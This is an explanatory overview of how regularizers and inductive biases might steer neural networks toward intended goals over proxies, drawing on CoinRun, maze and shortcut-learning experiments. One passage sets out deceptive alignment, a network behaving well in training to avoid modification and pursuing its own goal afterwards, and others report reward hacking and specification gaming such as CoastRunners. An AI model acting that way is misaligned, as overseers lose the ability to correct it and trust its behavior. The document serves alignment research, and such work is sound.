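# Engineering inductive biases to favor intended objectives

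## What it means to build in a preference for the intended goal

An inductive bias is whatever makes a training process favor one solution over another when both fit the training data. Engineers have long relied on such biases to make neural networks more accurate on new inputs. AI safety researchers have proposed also using them to influence which goal a network learns when several goals would earn the same reward in training. The standard example of that situation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin.

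Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to play CoinRun from the pixels on the screen. In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions, and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. A program generated the levels, so the network could not rely on memorizing a route and had to learn to clear obstacles and dodge enemies. The character always started at the left, and in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin at random reachable spots. The trained network still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

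Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got the same result with a different training algorithm and a different network. They also made the coin invisible, which left the agent's rewards nearly unchanged. The agent apparently collected coins only by bumping into them on its way right. In the original experiment, however, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

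In CoinRun, the intended objective, the goal the designers want the system to pursue even in situations absent from training, is to collect the coin. Running to the right is a proxy objective, a different goal that earns about the same reward in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy objective, even though the training reward was correct. When Shah and colleagues turned another agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of competence rather than goal misgeneralization. To tell the two apart, researchers need a disambiguating test, which uses inputs on which the intended and proxy objectives call for different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports such tests, and the agents that earned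 little true reward on them scored well on a measure of the proxy goal that training had never used.

Language models fail in the same way. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer counterpart of CoinRun, in which a model was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The trained model chose answers by position. The paper notes that writers on language models classify such results as reward hacking. In its narrower sense, that term means getting a high measured reward by exploiting errors in the reward, but the reward here had no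 errors.

### How training settles on one goal

A neural network is a large formula whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. In a prediction task it measures the size of the network's errors, and in reinforcement learning it is roughly the reward the network failed to get. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. A regularizer is an extra term in the loss, or a change to the training procedure, that favors some solutions for reasons other than how well they fit the training data.

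A model with two weights can show the problem. Suppose it predicts reward as w₁c + w₂r, where c is 1 if the character touches a coin and 0 otherwise, and r is 2 at the right end of the level and 0 elsewhere. The right end gets the larger value because its wall fills more of the screen than a coin does, which makes it a stronger signal. Touching a coin earns a reward of 1, and in training the coin is always at the right end, so the loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)². This is zero whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so the data don't favor the solution that puts weight only on the coin (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) over the one that puts weight only on the right end (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0.5).

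Gradient descent still ends at one particular point. Starting from zero, it moves w₂ twice as fast as w₁, because the stronger signal makes the loss twice as sensitive to w₂, and it stops at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. The finished model predicts 0.8 for a right end without a coin and 0.2 for a coin elsewhere. This preference for the right end is an inductive bias. It comes from the scale of the inputs, the starting point and the training procedure, and nobody wrote it into the loss.

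Suppose the loss also includes a regularizer such as 0.1 × w₂². The total is then zero only at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the model learns to put weight only on the coin and fits the training data as well as before. A penalty on w₁ would instead have led it to put weight only on the proxy. This method works because the designer knew which weight carried the proxy. In a large network there is usually no such weight, so designers have to look for a general property, such as simplicity or running time, on which the two goals differ.

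Some bias of this kind is unavoidable. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the training examples. He argued that a learner without such a bias could predict nothing beyond those examples.

Experiments are needed to find out which goals the default biases of real networks favor, and the results can reverse between similar set-ups. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended objective when the proxy rests on simpler features or gives reward more often. In one experiment they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation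 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents in mazes, with the same algorithm, on objects of three colors and four shapes, but found that shape usually influenced the agents more than color. They also found that a goal learned in a first stage of training still affected behavior after a second stage had trained the agent on a different one. A designer apparently cannot infer a network's preferences from its general type.

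Besides breaking ties, a bias can favor a solution that fits the training data slightly worse than another. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. In its simplest form, the theory gives each group of similar solutions a score of nℓ + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples, ℓ the average loss and λ a measure of complexity. An idealized Bayesian learner prefers the lowest score. The first term grows faster, so the learner prefers the more accurate solution once it has enough data, but until then it can prefer a simpler, slightly less accurate one. For example, if the intended solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a complexity higher by 10 (invented numbers), the learner prefers the simpler, unintended solution until about 117,000 examples. This analysis applies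 to Bayesian inference, and how closely gradient descent follows it is unsettled. However, the paper cites an experiment on transformers (the type of network behind current language models) in which training approached the simpler solution first and the more complex one later.

### What a network's objective is

Under the working definition, an objective is what a network reliably steers toward, whether or not it contains an explicit goal. Shah and colleagues also define goals by behavior, and add that a model need not represent the goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it.

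Several goals can fit the same behavior, and telling them apart takes further experiments. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall next to the coin's usual position. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Oddly, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that acts, had learned a different proxy. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values.

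A purely behavioral definition may also seem too broad. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out that even a bottle cap has the behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Langosco and colleagues respond with a statistical test of whether a given path is more probable if it came from some policy that pursues a goal or from some fixed policy that pursues none. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of goal-directedness of 0.9999 for a policy that headed for the wrong place and 0.07 for one that got stuck. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

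Brown and Young put 108 agents into mazes that each held two objects, 276 pairings in all, and recorded which object each agent reached first. The agents had trained only in mazes with a single object, so erratic behavior would not have been surprising. Yet when Brown and Young fitted one score per object to part of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object it would favor in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The choices were coherent enough that it makes sense to ask what such a network steers toward, at least in toy mazes.

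Some networks may have goals in a stronger sense. Hubinger and colleagues describe learned optimizers, which they call "mesa-optimizers", as networks that search through possible plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. In 2019 they expected these mainly from systems more advanced than any then in existence. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since described the mechanism of planning in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A learned optimizer would make deceptive alignment possible. In this hypothesized case, a model with a different goal from the intended one behaves well in training because it expects this to serve its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that is rewarded in training for reaching corner A of a grid, while its own objective is to reach corner B. There are five rounds, and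 training can alter the network only after the first two. If the network goes to B in the first round, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three. Deceptive alignment requires that the network's objective extend past the next update, that the network have some model of what training selects for, and that it expect the threat of modification to end.

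### Correcting the reward, changing the data, changing the bias

When the reward is wrong, the remedy is to correct it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the best-known case, the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players scored by hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never needed to finish the race, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of failure goal misspecification and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization, which it illustrates with the coin in CoinRun. The reward in CoinRun needs no correction, because the agent was already rewarded only for getting the coin.

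Changing the data means adding situations in which the intended and unintended goals lead to different behavior. In the two-weight model, one example of a coin away from the right end forces w₁ = 1 and therefore w₂ = 0. Mixing levels with a displaced coin into CoinRun's training has much the same effect. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that most current alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, are fundamentally ways of shaping the data. Shah and colleagues consider this approach difficult because designers would have to anticipate every relevant feature that stayed constant in training and might change later. Deceptive alignment would be even harder to address this way. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) notes that a model that does what its designers intend and a deceptive one would behave identically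 during training. More examples would not distinguish them if the deceptive model recognized the examples as training.

Shah and colleagues observe that their account of goal misgeneralization does not predict which of two goals a network will learn, only that either could result. Inductive biases will typically make one much more likely, they note, so a better understanding of those biases might allow prediction. With a sufficiently good understanding, they write, designers may be able to "change the inductive biases in order to favor the intended goal". They offer this as a suggestion for research, without a method or an experiment. Langosco and colleagues similarly end their discussion of the yellow gem by naming a different inductive bias as one of the things that might be needed.

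Several kinds of intervention could build in this preference, though most began as ways to improve accuracy, speed or stability. Any of them can reduce performance on the tasks the model is meant to do, and none can favor the intended objective unless it affects that objective and the proxy differently.

- Weight decay charges a network for large weights, and description-length penalties charge it for the number of bits needed to write it down.
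- Penalties on computation express a speed prior, a preference for solutions that need less computation to run; some theorists hope that they would disfavor deception.
- An information bottleneck limits how much a network can carry forward about its input, so that it has to discard detail.
- Restrictive architectures put some solutions out of reach altogether, for instance by giving the network no memory from one step to the next.
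- Training toward human-like representations pushes a network to group things as people do, in the hope that it will also generalize as people would.
- A KL penalty keeps a model close to an earlier one, the reference model, at a cost proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) between their outputs.
- Early stopping ends training before the loss has bottomed out, while sharpness penalties steer training away from solutions whose loss climbs steeply when the weights change slightly.
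- Entropy bonuses pay a reinforcement learner for keeping its choice of actions varied.

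## When a built-in preference can change the learned goal

These interventions penalize different things, but the case for using any of them to influence a network's goal takes the same form. It rests on five premises:

1. Several objectives fit the training data about equally well.
2. The intended objective differs from its rivals in some property, such as simplicity or speed, and the difference runs in the direction the designers plan to favor.
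3. The penalty they implement measures that property.
4. Training responds to the penalty.
5. The capability cost, meaning the performance on wanted tasks that the penalty takes away, is acceptable.

### A penalty as a prior

Most of the penalties add a term λC to the training loss L. Here C is the cost of a solution, counted in bits, steps or whatever unit the designers chose, and λ sets the price per unit. If L is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the training data, this sum has a Bayesian reading:

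exp(−(L + λC)) = exp(−L) × exp(−λC)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the data given the model. The second acts as the prior in Bayes' rule, which is the probability of the model before any data arrive. The penalty therefore acts as a prior proportional to exp(−λC), so each unit increase in C divides a solution's prior probability by e^λ. A restrictive architecture is the limiting case, where some solutions have infinite C and a prior of zero.

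Suppose the intended objective and a proxy fit the data equally well, the intended one scores 3 units higher on the penalized quantity, and λ is 1. Because the fit is equal, only the penalty affects the odds, which are e³, or about 20 to 1, against the intended objective. Doubling λ makes them about 400 to 1 against it, and halving λ makes them about 4.5 to 1. If the intended objective scored 3 units lower instead, the odds with λ at 1 would be about 20 to 1 in its favor. The sign of the difference therefore matters more than the strength of the penalty, because when the intended objective scores higher, a stronger penalty only increases the odds against it.

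The effect of training examples is measured in the same units. In the unfavorable case, one example on which the proxy's loss is 3 units higher brings the odds back to even, and a second such example makes them 20 to 1 in favor of the intended objective. Premise 1 therefore requires only that the gap in fit be small compared with λ times the gap in cost.

The calculation also assumes that there is only one competing proxy. If there were forty, each penalized 3 units more than the intended objective, the intended objective would be 20 times as probable as any one of them, but its overall probability would still be only about one in three.

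Gradient descent does not pick solutions in proportion to these odds. In the two-weight model of CoinRun, any positive multiple of w₂² would eventually have moved all the weight to the coin. A tiny multiple would have taken longer, perhaps longer than the designers were willing to train.

### Whether biases only break ties

Maze experiments suggest that an inductive bias can influence the learned goal even when reward favors a different one. This challenges the picture suggested by Premise 1, in which reward eliminates the bad goals and the bias only chooses among the rest. Langosco and colleagues trained networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In one version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner, so heading for the corner and heading for the cheese earned the same reward. In others, it was placed at random within a region around that corner. A mouse that went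 to the corner would then often miss the cheese, so if the bias only broke ties, reward should have eliminated the corner as a goal. Yet the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

In the online post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) examined the network whose training region measured 5 × 5 squares. They put the cheese anywhere in the maze and looked at mazes with a "decision square", a fork where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of these mazes. In the rest, it often went to the top right and occasionally to neither place.

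The choice was partly predictable. In the follow-up paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues used three distances in each maze to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after controlling for path length, although only path length affects how soon the reward arrives. They concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one prevails.

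A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues argues that this result counts against the tie-breaking picture, because the network learned to go to the corner even though doing so did not maximize reward in the 5 × 5 training mazes. Someone replied by asking whether anyone holds the tie-breaking view, since it would imply that training nearly always produces a network that has memorized its training data.

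According to the same discussion, the mouse always found the cheese in the test mazes when the cheese was inside the 5 × 5 region. A policy such as "head for the top right, and take the cheese when it is near" would therefore have earned full reward in training. On this reading there was a tie after all, but it was between whole policies that had the two named goals as ingredients. Premise 1 still holds if "objective" covers such mixtures, but training need not settle on either the cheese or the corner.

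Shah and colleagues found a similar mixture in a game they call Monster Gridworld. The agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields gave protection but no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, so an agent that always preferred shields to apples did well. In episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early. The agent trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields when it could have collected apples, though less consistently than an agent that cared only about shields would have. The training data contained enough information to tell the goals apart, because the agent ate apples and never got a reward for a shield, but the unintended goal reduced reward too little for training to remove it.

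A penalty may change how much weight a network gives to each of several goals, or which goal prevails in a given situation, without replacing one goal with another. An experimenter who tests only one kind of situation could miss the change or overstate it.

### Which goal is cheaper

In several of the known failures, premise 2 seems to be reversed, with the unintended goal being the simpler one. An agent can run right in CoinRun without detecting the coin, and a model can always choose option A without understanding the question. In Monster Gridworld, the intended rule includes a condition (prefer shields only while there are monsters) that the unintended rule drops. A penalty on complexity would probably have favored the proxy in all three cases. These cases are a skewed sample, however. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization,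 and researchers who want an agent to fail have good reason to choose a proxy that is easy to learn. Penalties on computation are proposed in the hope of disfavoring deceptive models, which may have to do extra reasoning to behave well in training.

An argument about simplicity doesn't carry over to speed. A program that tries every possible answer until one works is short but may take a very long time to run. A designer who believes that the intended objective has the shorter description still needs a separate reason to think it is faster to compute.

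Some participants in the debate over deceptive alignment doubt that arguments of this kind can settle much. They think biases this subtle are very hard to reason about without current systems or theoretical models that closely resemble the case in question, and that the answer probably depends on the future system's overall structure. The conflicting results on color and shape in mazes support this caution.

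Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause of the original color preference by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. Each agent's network received an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, with yellow represented as red and green together. After training agents to reach a yellow line, they offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a green line. Many chose the green line, as if they preferred shape. The researchers' explanation is that each agent had learned to find its goal mainly through one of the grids, and that those relying on green recognized the green line. An agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for about 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. Some agents fitted the explanation poorly, and one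 may have learned the shape after all. Still, a designer trying to favor "shape over color" would have been using categories that didn't match most of what the networks had learned.

Brown and Young measure such biases by simulating how training changes an agent's values, which they represent as ten numbers, one for each color or shape. A table of weights, S, describes how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. In the simplest case, training on a goal with features g gives another object, with features x, a value proportional to x·SSᵀg, which measures how similar the two objects are to this kind of network. The same 57 fitted numbers were used for all 298 agents, and a version fitted only to agents trained in one stage successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. The table describes one type of network in one family of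 mazes, so a designer would have to refit it for any other system.

### From the theory to the penalty

Premise 3 can fail even when premise 2 is true. In theoretical work, the simplicity of a solution usually means the length of the shortest program that produces it, which no general procedure can compute. Engineers substitute something they can compute and gradient descent can reduce, most often the squared size of the weights, which is a poor measure of simplicity. In theory, the speed of a solution is the number of steps it takes. But an ordinary feedforward network performs the same operations on every input, whichever goal it has learned, so a penalty on steps has no effect unless designers give the network a way to stop early. An argument that the intended objective is simpler or faster in the theoretical sense is therefore weak evidence that an actual penalty will favor it, unless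 someone has shown that the penalty and the theoretical measure agree on the goals in question.

Training may also fail to respond, as premise 4 requires. In Brown and Young's simulation, reward's effect on an agent's values is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent reaches its goal object. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.98, so once an agent succeeds reliably, for whatever reason, reward hardly changes its values. Consistent with this, when the goals of two training stages shared a feature, their real agents came to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. A penalty introduced late might therefore have to weaken the agent's preference for the proxy before reward could teach it anything else. The effect of order shouldn't be overstated, though, because a version of the simulation that ignored the order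 of the stages predicted the agents' preferences almost as well.

The loss of capability in premise 5 arises because a penalty on a whole network applies to its skills as well as its goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ability to dodge enemies adds 50 units to a network's penalty before weighting by λ and lowers its training loss by 40. At λ = 1, the network scores better without the skill. At λ = 0.5, the skill adds only 25 to the weighted penalty and is worth keeping, but the weaker penalty also cuts the odds between two goals 3 units apart from 20:1 to 4.5:1.

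Designers could avoid this trade-off if a network kept its goal in a separate part that they could penalize on its own. The maze network had no such part. Among the 128 channels (grids of internal activity) at one point in the network, Mini and colleagues found eleven that tracked the position of the cheese. They could often draw the mouse to a chosen place by raising a single value in one of these channels, and editing all eleven worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also tracked it.

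### What counts as evidence

To show that a penalty changed a network's goal, an experiment needs training data that leave the goal ambiguous, and it must use the same data with and without the penalty. Otherwise the data may have caused the difference. It also needs a test that distinguishes the possible goals, which placing the goal at random doesn't fully provide. In the mazes of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, randomly placed cheese could still land in the corner where it had been during training. Turner and colleagues dealt with a related problem by counting only mazes with a fork between the two goals. The test also needs a baseline for accidental choices. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents on their way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of tests as a full preference for it.

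Experimenters have to report capability alongside preference. In the same study, trained agents took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for agents moving at random, but even the random agents usually reached one before time ran out. A penalty that destroyed an agent's capability could therefore reduce a strong measured preference for the proxy to near one half, which would look like a partial success. Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring that a model visibly keep its skills in the new setting and score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task. They also ask whether the model could have achieved the intended goal there.

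Experiments also need several random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed could reverse an agent's preference. Suppose that half of all runs end in the intended goal whether or not there is a penalty. An experimenter who compares one run of each kind will then have a one in four chance of seeing the penalty appear to fix the goal. With five runs of each kind, the chance that all five without the penalty fail and all five with it succeed is 1 in 1,024. Rare outcomes take far more runs to find. Of 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Five runs would have had about a 1% chance of including such an agent. Brown and Young used only one seed per agent and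 relied on their large number of similar training sequences instead.

Lastly, the experimenter should remove the penalty, continue training on the same ambiguous data and repeat the test. A penalty can suppress a proxy goal while it applies but allow the goal to return once it is removed. Brown and Young found that early goals outlast later training, which gives some reason to expect that a penalty applied from the start could have a lasting effect. However, their second stage changed the object that earned the reward, which is a different test from removing a penalty.

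## Weight decay and description-length penalties

The most widely used regularizers act on a network's weights. L2 regularization adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, and L1 regularization adds λ times the sum of their absolute values. The L2 penalty pushes large weights toward zero strongly and small ones only weakly, so it tends to spread a computation over many weights. The L1 penalty pushes all nonzero weights toward zero with equal strength, which drives many of them to exactly zero.

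Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to an L2 penalty. The penalty λw² has the gradient 2λw, so a step of size η multiplies the weight by 1 − 2ηλ and then applies the gradient of the loss. The equivalence fails for Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's gradient. Many engineers therefore use AdamW, which applies the decay separately. Early stopping can also act like an L2 penalty, since weights that start near zero have less time to grow.

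A description-length penalty measures a network's complexity in bits. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen put forward in 1978, the best model minimizes |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis (the network) and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the data with the network's help. A network that assigns the data a probability of p can encode them in about −log₂ p bits, so ordinary training for prediction already reduces |D:H|, and the regularizer adds |H|. Researchers have applied the principle to neural networks since at least the early 1990s, according to *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp (1993) minimized the encoding length of the weights together with the prediction error, while keeping the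 architecture fixed.

### Why a small weight can have a long description

Lan and colleagues count the bits in a weight by writing it as a fraction. The sign takes one bit. The numerator and denominator each take their binary digits, plus a run of ones, one per digit, to mark the length and a zero to end the run. A weight of 1, written 1/1, takes 7 bits, and a weight of 1/10 takes 13.

A weight's size is a poor guide to this count. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.02234, which is smaller than 0.1 but becomes 1117/50,000 as a fraction. In the code above it takes 57 bits, over four times as many as 0.1, yet its L2 penalty is only about a twentieth as large. In principle, a network could store its whole training set in the digits of one small weight with almost no L2 penalty. Lan and colleagues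 concede that gradient descent would probably never find weights that extreme, but milder forms of the problem could still occur.

The two penalties can also favor different features. Suppose a network has to output 1 and can compute this from either of two inputs. One is a shortcut, which predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, and its value is 10. The other is reliable, and its value is 1. The network needs a weight of 0.1 to use the shortcut and a weight of 1 to use the reliable feature. The L2 penalty is 100 times larger for the reliable feature (1 versus 0.01) and the L1 penalty is 10 times larger, so both favor the shortcut. The fraction code favors the reliable feature, whose weight takes 7 bits to encode, compared with 13 for the shortcut's.

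That reversal is not evidence that the code is better, because neither penalty depends on how reliable a feature is. If an engineer divided the shortcut by 10 before training, both features would need a weight of 1, and each of the three penalties would be the same for both.

The solution with the smallest L2 penalty is a mixture, with weights of about 0.099 and 0.0099, in which the shortcut supplies 99% of the output. In the two-weight model of CoinRun, the mixture that gradient descent reaches from zero also has the smallest sum of squares of any weights that fit the data. An L2 penalty on both weights would shrink them a little and leave their ratio unchanged, unlike the penalty on the right end's weight alone.

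### Networks that start from a perfect solution

If a penalty favors the right solution, training that starts at that solution should stay there. Abudy and colleagues tested this with small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The networks had to predict the next symbol in six artificial languages, including Dyck-1, which consists of all strings of correctly matched parentheses. For each language, the researchers had a "golden" network whose predicted probabilities matched the true ones. They trained from it under different penalties and measured how far the trained network's |D:H| on test strings exceeded the smallest possible value.

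They did this in three ways. One experiment used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the ones that score better. It started with a single golden network among random ones and could change both weights and architecture. Another experiment started with only copies of the golden network and allowed changes to just the weights and biases (the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums). The last used gradient descent, which ruled out the description-length penalty because the number of bits in a fraction changes in jumps as the weight changes, leaving no gradient to follow.

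| Penalty | Genetic search, architecture free | Genetic search, architecture fixed | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 0.1% | 0.1% | not possible |
| L1 | 7.5% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| L2 | 10.7% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| None | 15.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

These gaps are for Dyck-1. The golden network for the gradient-descent runs started with a gap of 0.8%, and the genetic searches limited the length of networks even when there was no penalty.

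L2 doesn't measure how many bits it takes to describe a network, as the 10.7% result shows. The network behind that result encoded the training strings in 65 fewer bits than the golden one, but describing it took 1,140 bits, compared with 113 for the golden network. Its total was therefore 2,619 bits against 1,657, so choosing the network with the shortest two-part code would have easily ruled it out. It had fitted accidents of the training sample. It even gave zero probability to a symbol that occurs in the test strings, which would have made its error infinite if the researchers hadn't replaced such zeros with a tiny number.

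With a fixed architecture, the differences on Dyck-1 nearly vanish, so networks growing new parts caused much of the harm under L2. The differences remain large for some harder languages even when the architecture is fixed. On a fragment of English with relative clauses, the gap was 0.8% for description length, 39.3% for L2 and 38.4% for no penalty.

The description-length penalty didn't always keep the perfect solution either. For Dyck-2, which mixes parentheses with brackets, it shortened the network from 579 bits to 327 but worsened the fit by 9 bits, leaving the network 2.0% from the optimum. The comparison also somewhat favors this penalty, because the golden network for Dyck-1 came from an earlier search that used it. The gradient-descent runs used only one strength, λ = 1, so a weaker L1 or L2 penalty might have degraded the networks less.

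Lan and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in an LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network. They set its weights by hand to recognize strings of a's followed by equally many b's, and it handled every string up to 1,500 of each. The best network they trained on the same task first failed at 73 of each, just past the longest strings in its validation set. The hand-built network was an optimum under a description-length penalty, but not under L1, L2 or no penalty.

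The main obstacle to using this penalty is the computation it requires. Abudy and colleagues ran each genetic search on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, although the networks were small enough to describe in a few thousand bits. Gradient descent took under an hour on a personal computer. Abudy and colleagues suggest looking for differentiable approximations that keep the same preference. They have not tested the penalty on transformers.

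The languages also have correct rules with short descriptions, and the alternatives are mostly clumsy approximations of those rules. Goals may lack this property. If the proxy is the simpler rule, as it probably is in CoinRun, even a perfect description-length penalty would favor the proxy.

### Weight penalties and shortcuts

Experiments on shortcuts come closer to the choice between an intended objective and a proxy, although they test what a classifier relies on, not what an agent pursues. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a larger version of the two-feature example. Each item had a label of +1 or −1, a reliable feature equal to the label, a shortcut ten times as strong, and several hundred features that contained only noise. The shortcut matched the label in 90% of training items but only 10% of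 test items. A linear model trained without a penalty classified every training item correctly but fewer than 40% of the test items. It relied on the shortcut for the training items where the shortcut matched the label, and memorized the rest by their noise features.

Plain gradient descent favored the shortcut because it has an implicit L2 bias. When a linear model can separate the two classes, continued training turns it toward the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every item a margin of at least 1. The margin is the label times the model's output, so it is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. Reaching that margin takes smaller weights with the shortcut and some noise than with the reliable feature.

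In a version with 800 features, Puli and colleagues found that adding an explicit L2 penalty with λ = 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50%. Weaker penalties changed little, and stronger ones made the model worse than with no penalty. They suggest, as intuition rather than proof, that tightly limiting the size of the weights makes the model rely on the feature that gives the most output per unit of weight.

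Penalizing the model's squared output instead of its weights raised test accuracy to 100% in the version with 300 features. A model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut agrees with the label than where it disagrees, and this penalty discourages large margins. The model can then do best by giving every item about the same margin, which only the reliable feature allows. However, the method depends on the 10% of training items in which the two features disagree. CoinRun's training levels contain no such items, so the penalty would not help there.

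Weight penalties seem to depend on such exceptions too. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to tell whether a person was blond. Gender served as a shortcut because the training set contained few blond men. They measured error on whichever combination of hair color and gender the network classified least accurately. In ordinary training, raising the L2 strength from 0.0001 to 0.1 left this worst-group error unchanged or increased it. When they also gave the rare groups more weight in the loss, the stronger penalty greatly reduced worst-group error in large networks, though it increased average error.

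A large network can satisfy the reweighted loss by memorizing the few blond men in its training data. Under strong L2, the networks no longer fit every training example. Memorizing apparently required larger weights than the penalty allowed, so they had to learn a rule that also covered the rare groups. Without reweighting, a network with limited weights keeps its loss lowest by misclassifying the rare groups. L2 therefore seems to have made the networks use information that the reweighted data already contained. The CelebA runs with strong L2 also used a learning rate 100 times lower, but the same pattern appeared in two other data sets, where the researchers trained simpler models to convergence.

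Puli and colleagues report a more favorable result on CelebA without reweighting. Worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points across combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and the best combination had a large learning rate. They think large values of both made training too unstable for the margins to grow. Since the two settings varied together, the result doesn't show what weight decay would have done alone. They also chose the best combination using validation images labeled by group, which amounts to having a disambiguating test.

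A weight penalty may also suppress the features it is supposed to protect. Suppose the right answer is the sum of two causes, U₁ + U₂, and a shortcut S equals that sum throughout training. A model that uses only the causes needs two weights of 1, while one that uses only the shortcut needs a single weight of 1. The L1 penalty is 2 for the first model and 1 for the second, and minimizing it puts all the weight on the shortcut. Minimizing the L2 penalty gives a weight of 2/3 on the shortcut and 1/3 on each cause.

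In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) tested L1 and L2 penalties on synthetic data. When the shortcut was correlated with causes that the designers had not identified, L1 gave the shortcut all the weight and L2 split the weight between the shortcut and those causes. The researchers had derived that L2 can only reduce a shortcut's weight, but in this experiment both penalties increased the model's dependence on it. The penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with causes that the designers had identified and exempted from the penalty, but even then they stopped working when the researchers replaced the linear model with a neural network.

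Their results on real data also varied. On handwritten digits whose color gave away the label, a wide range of strengths stopped the model from relying on color. In a language task where a negation word such as "not" was a shortcut for judging that two sentences contradict each other, strengths above 0.01 made the model rely less on negation words but also made it worse at the task.

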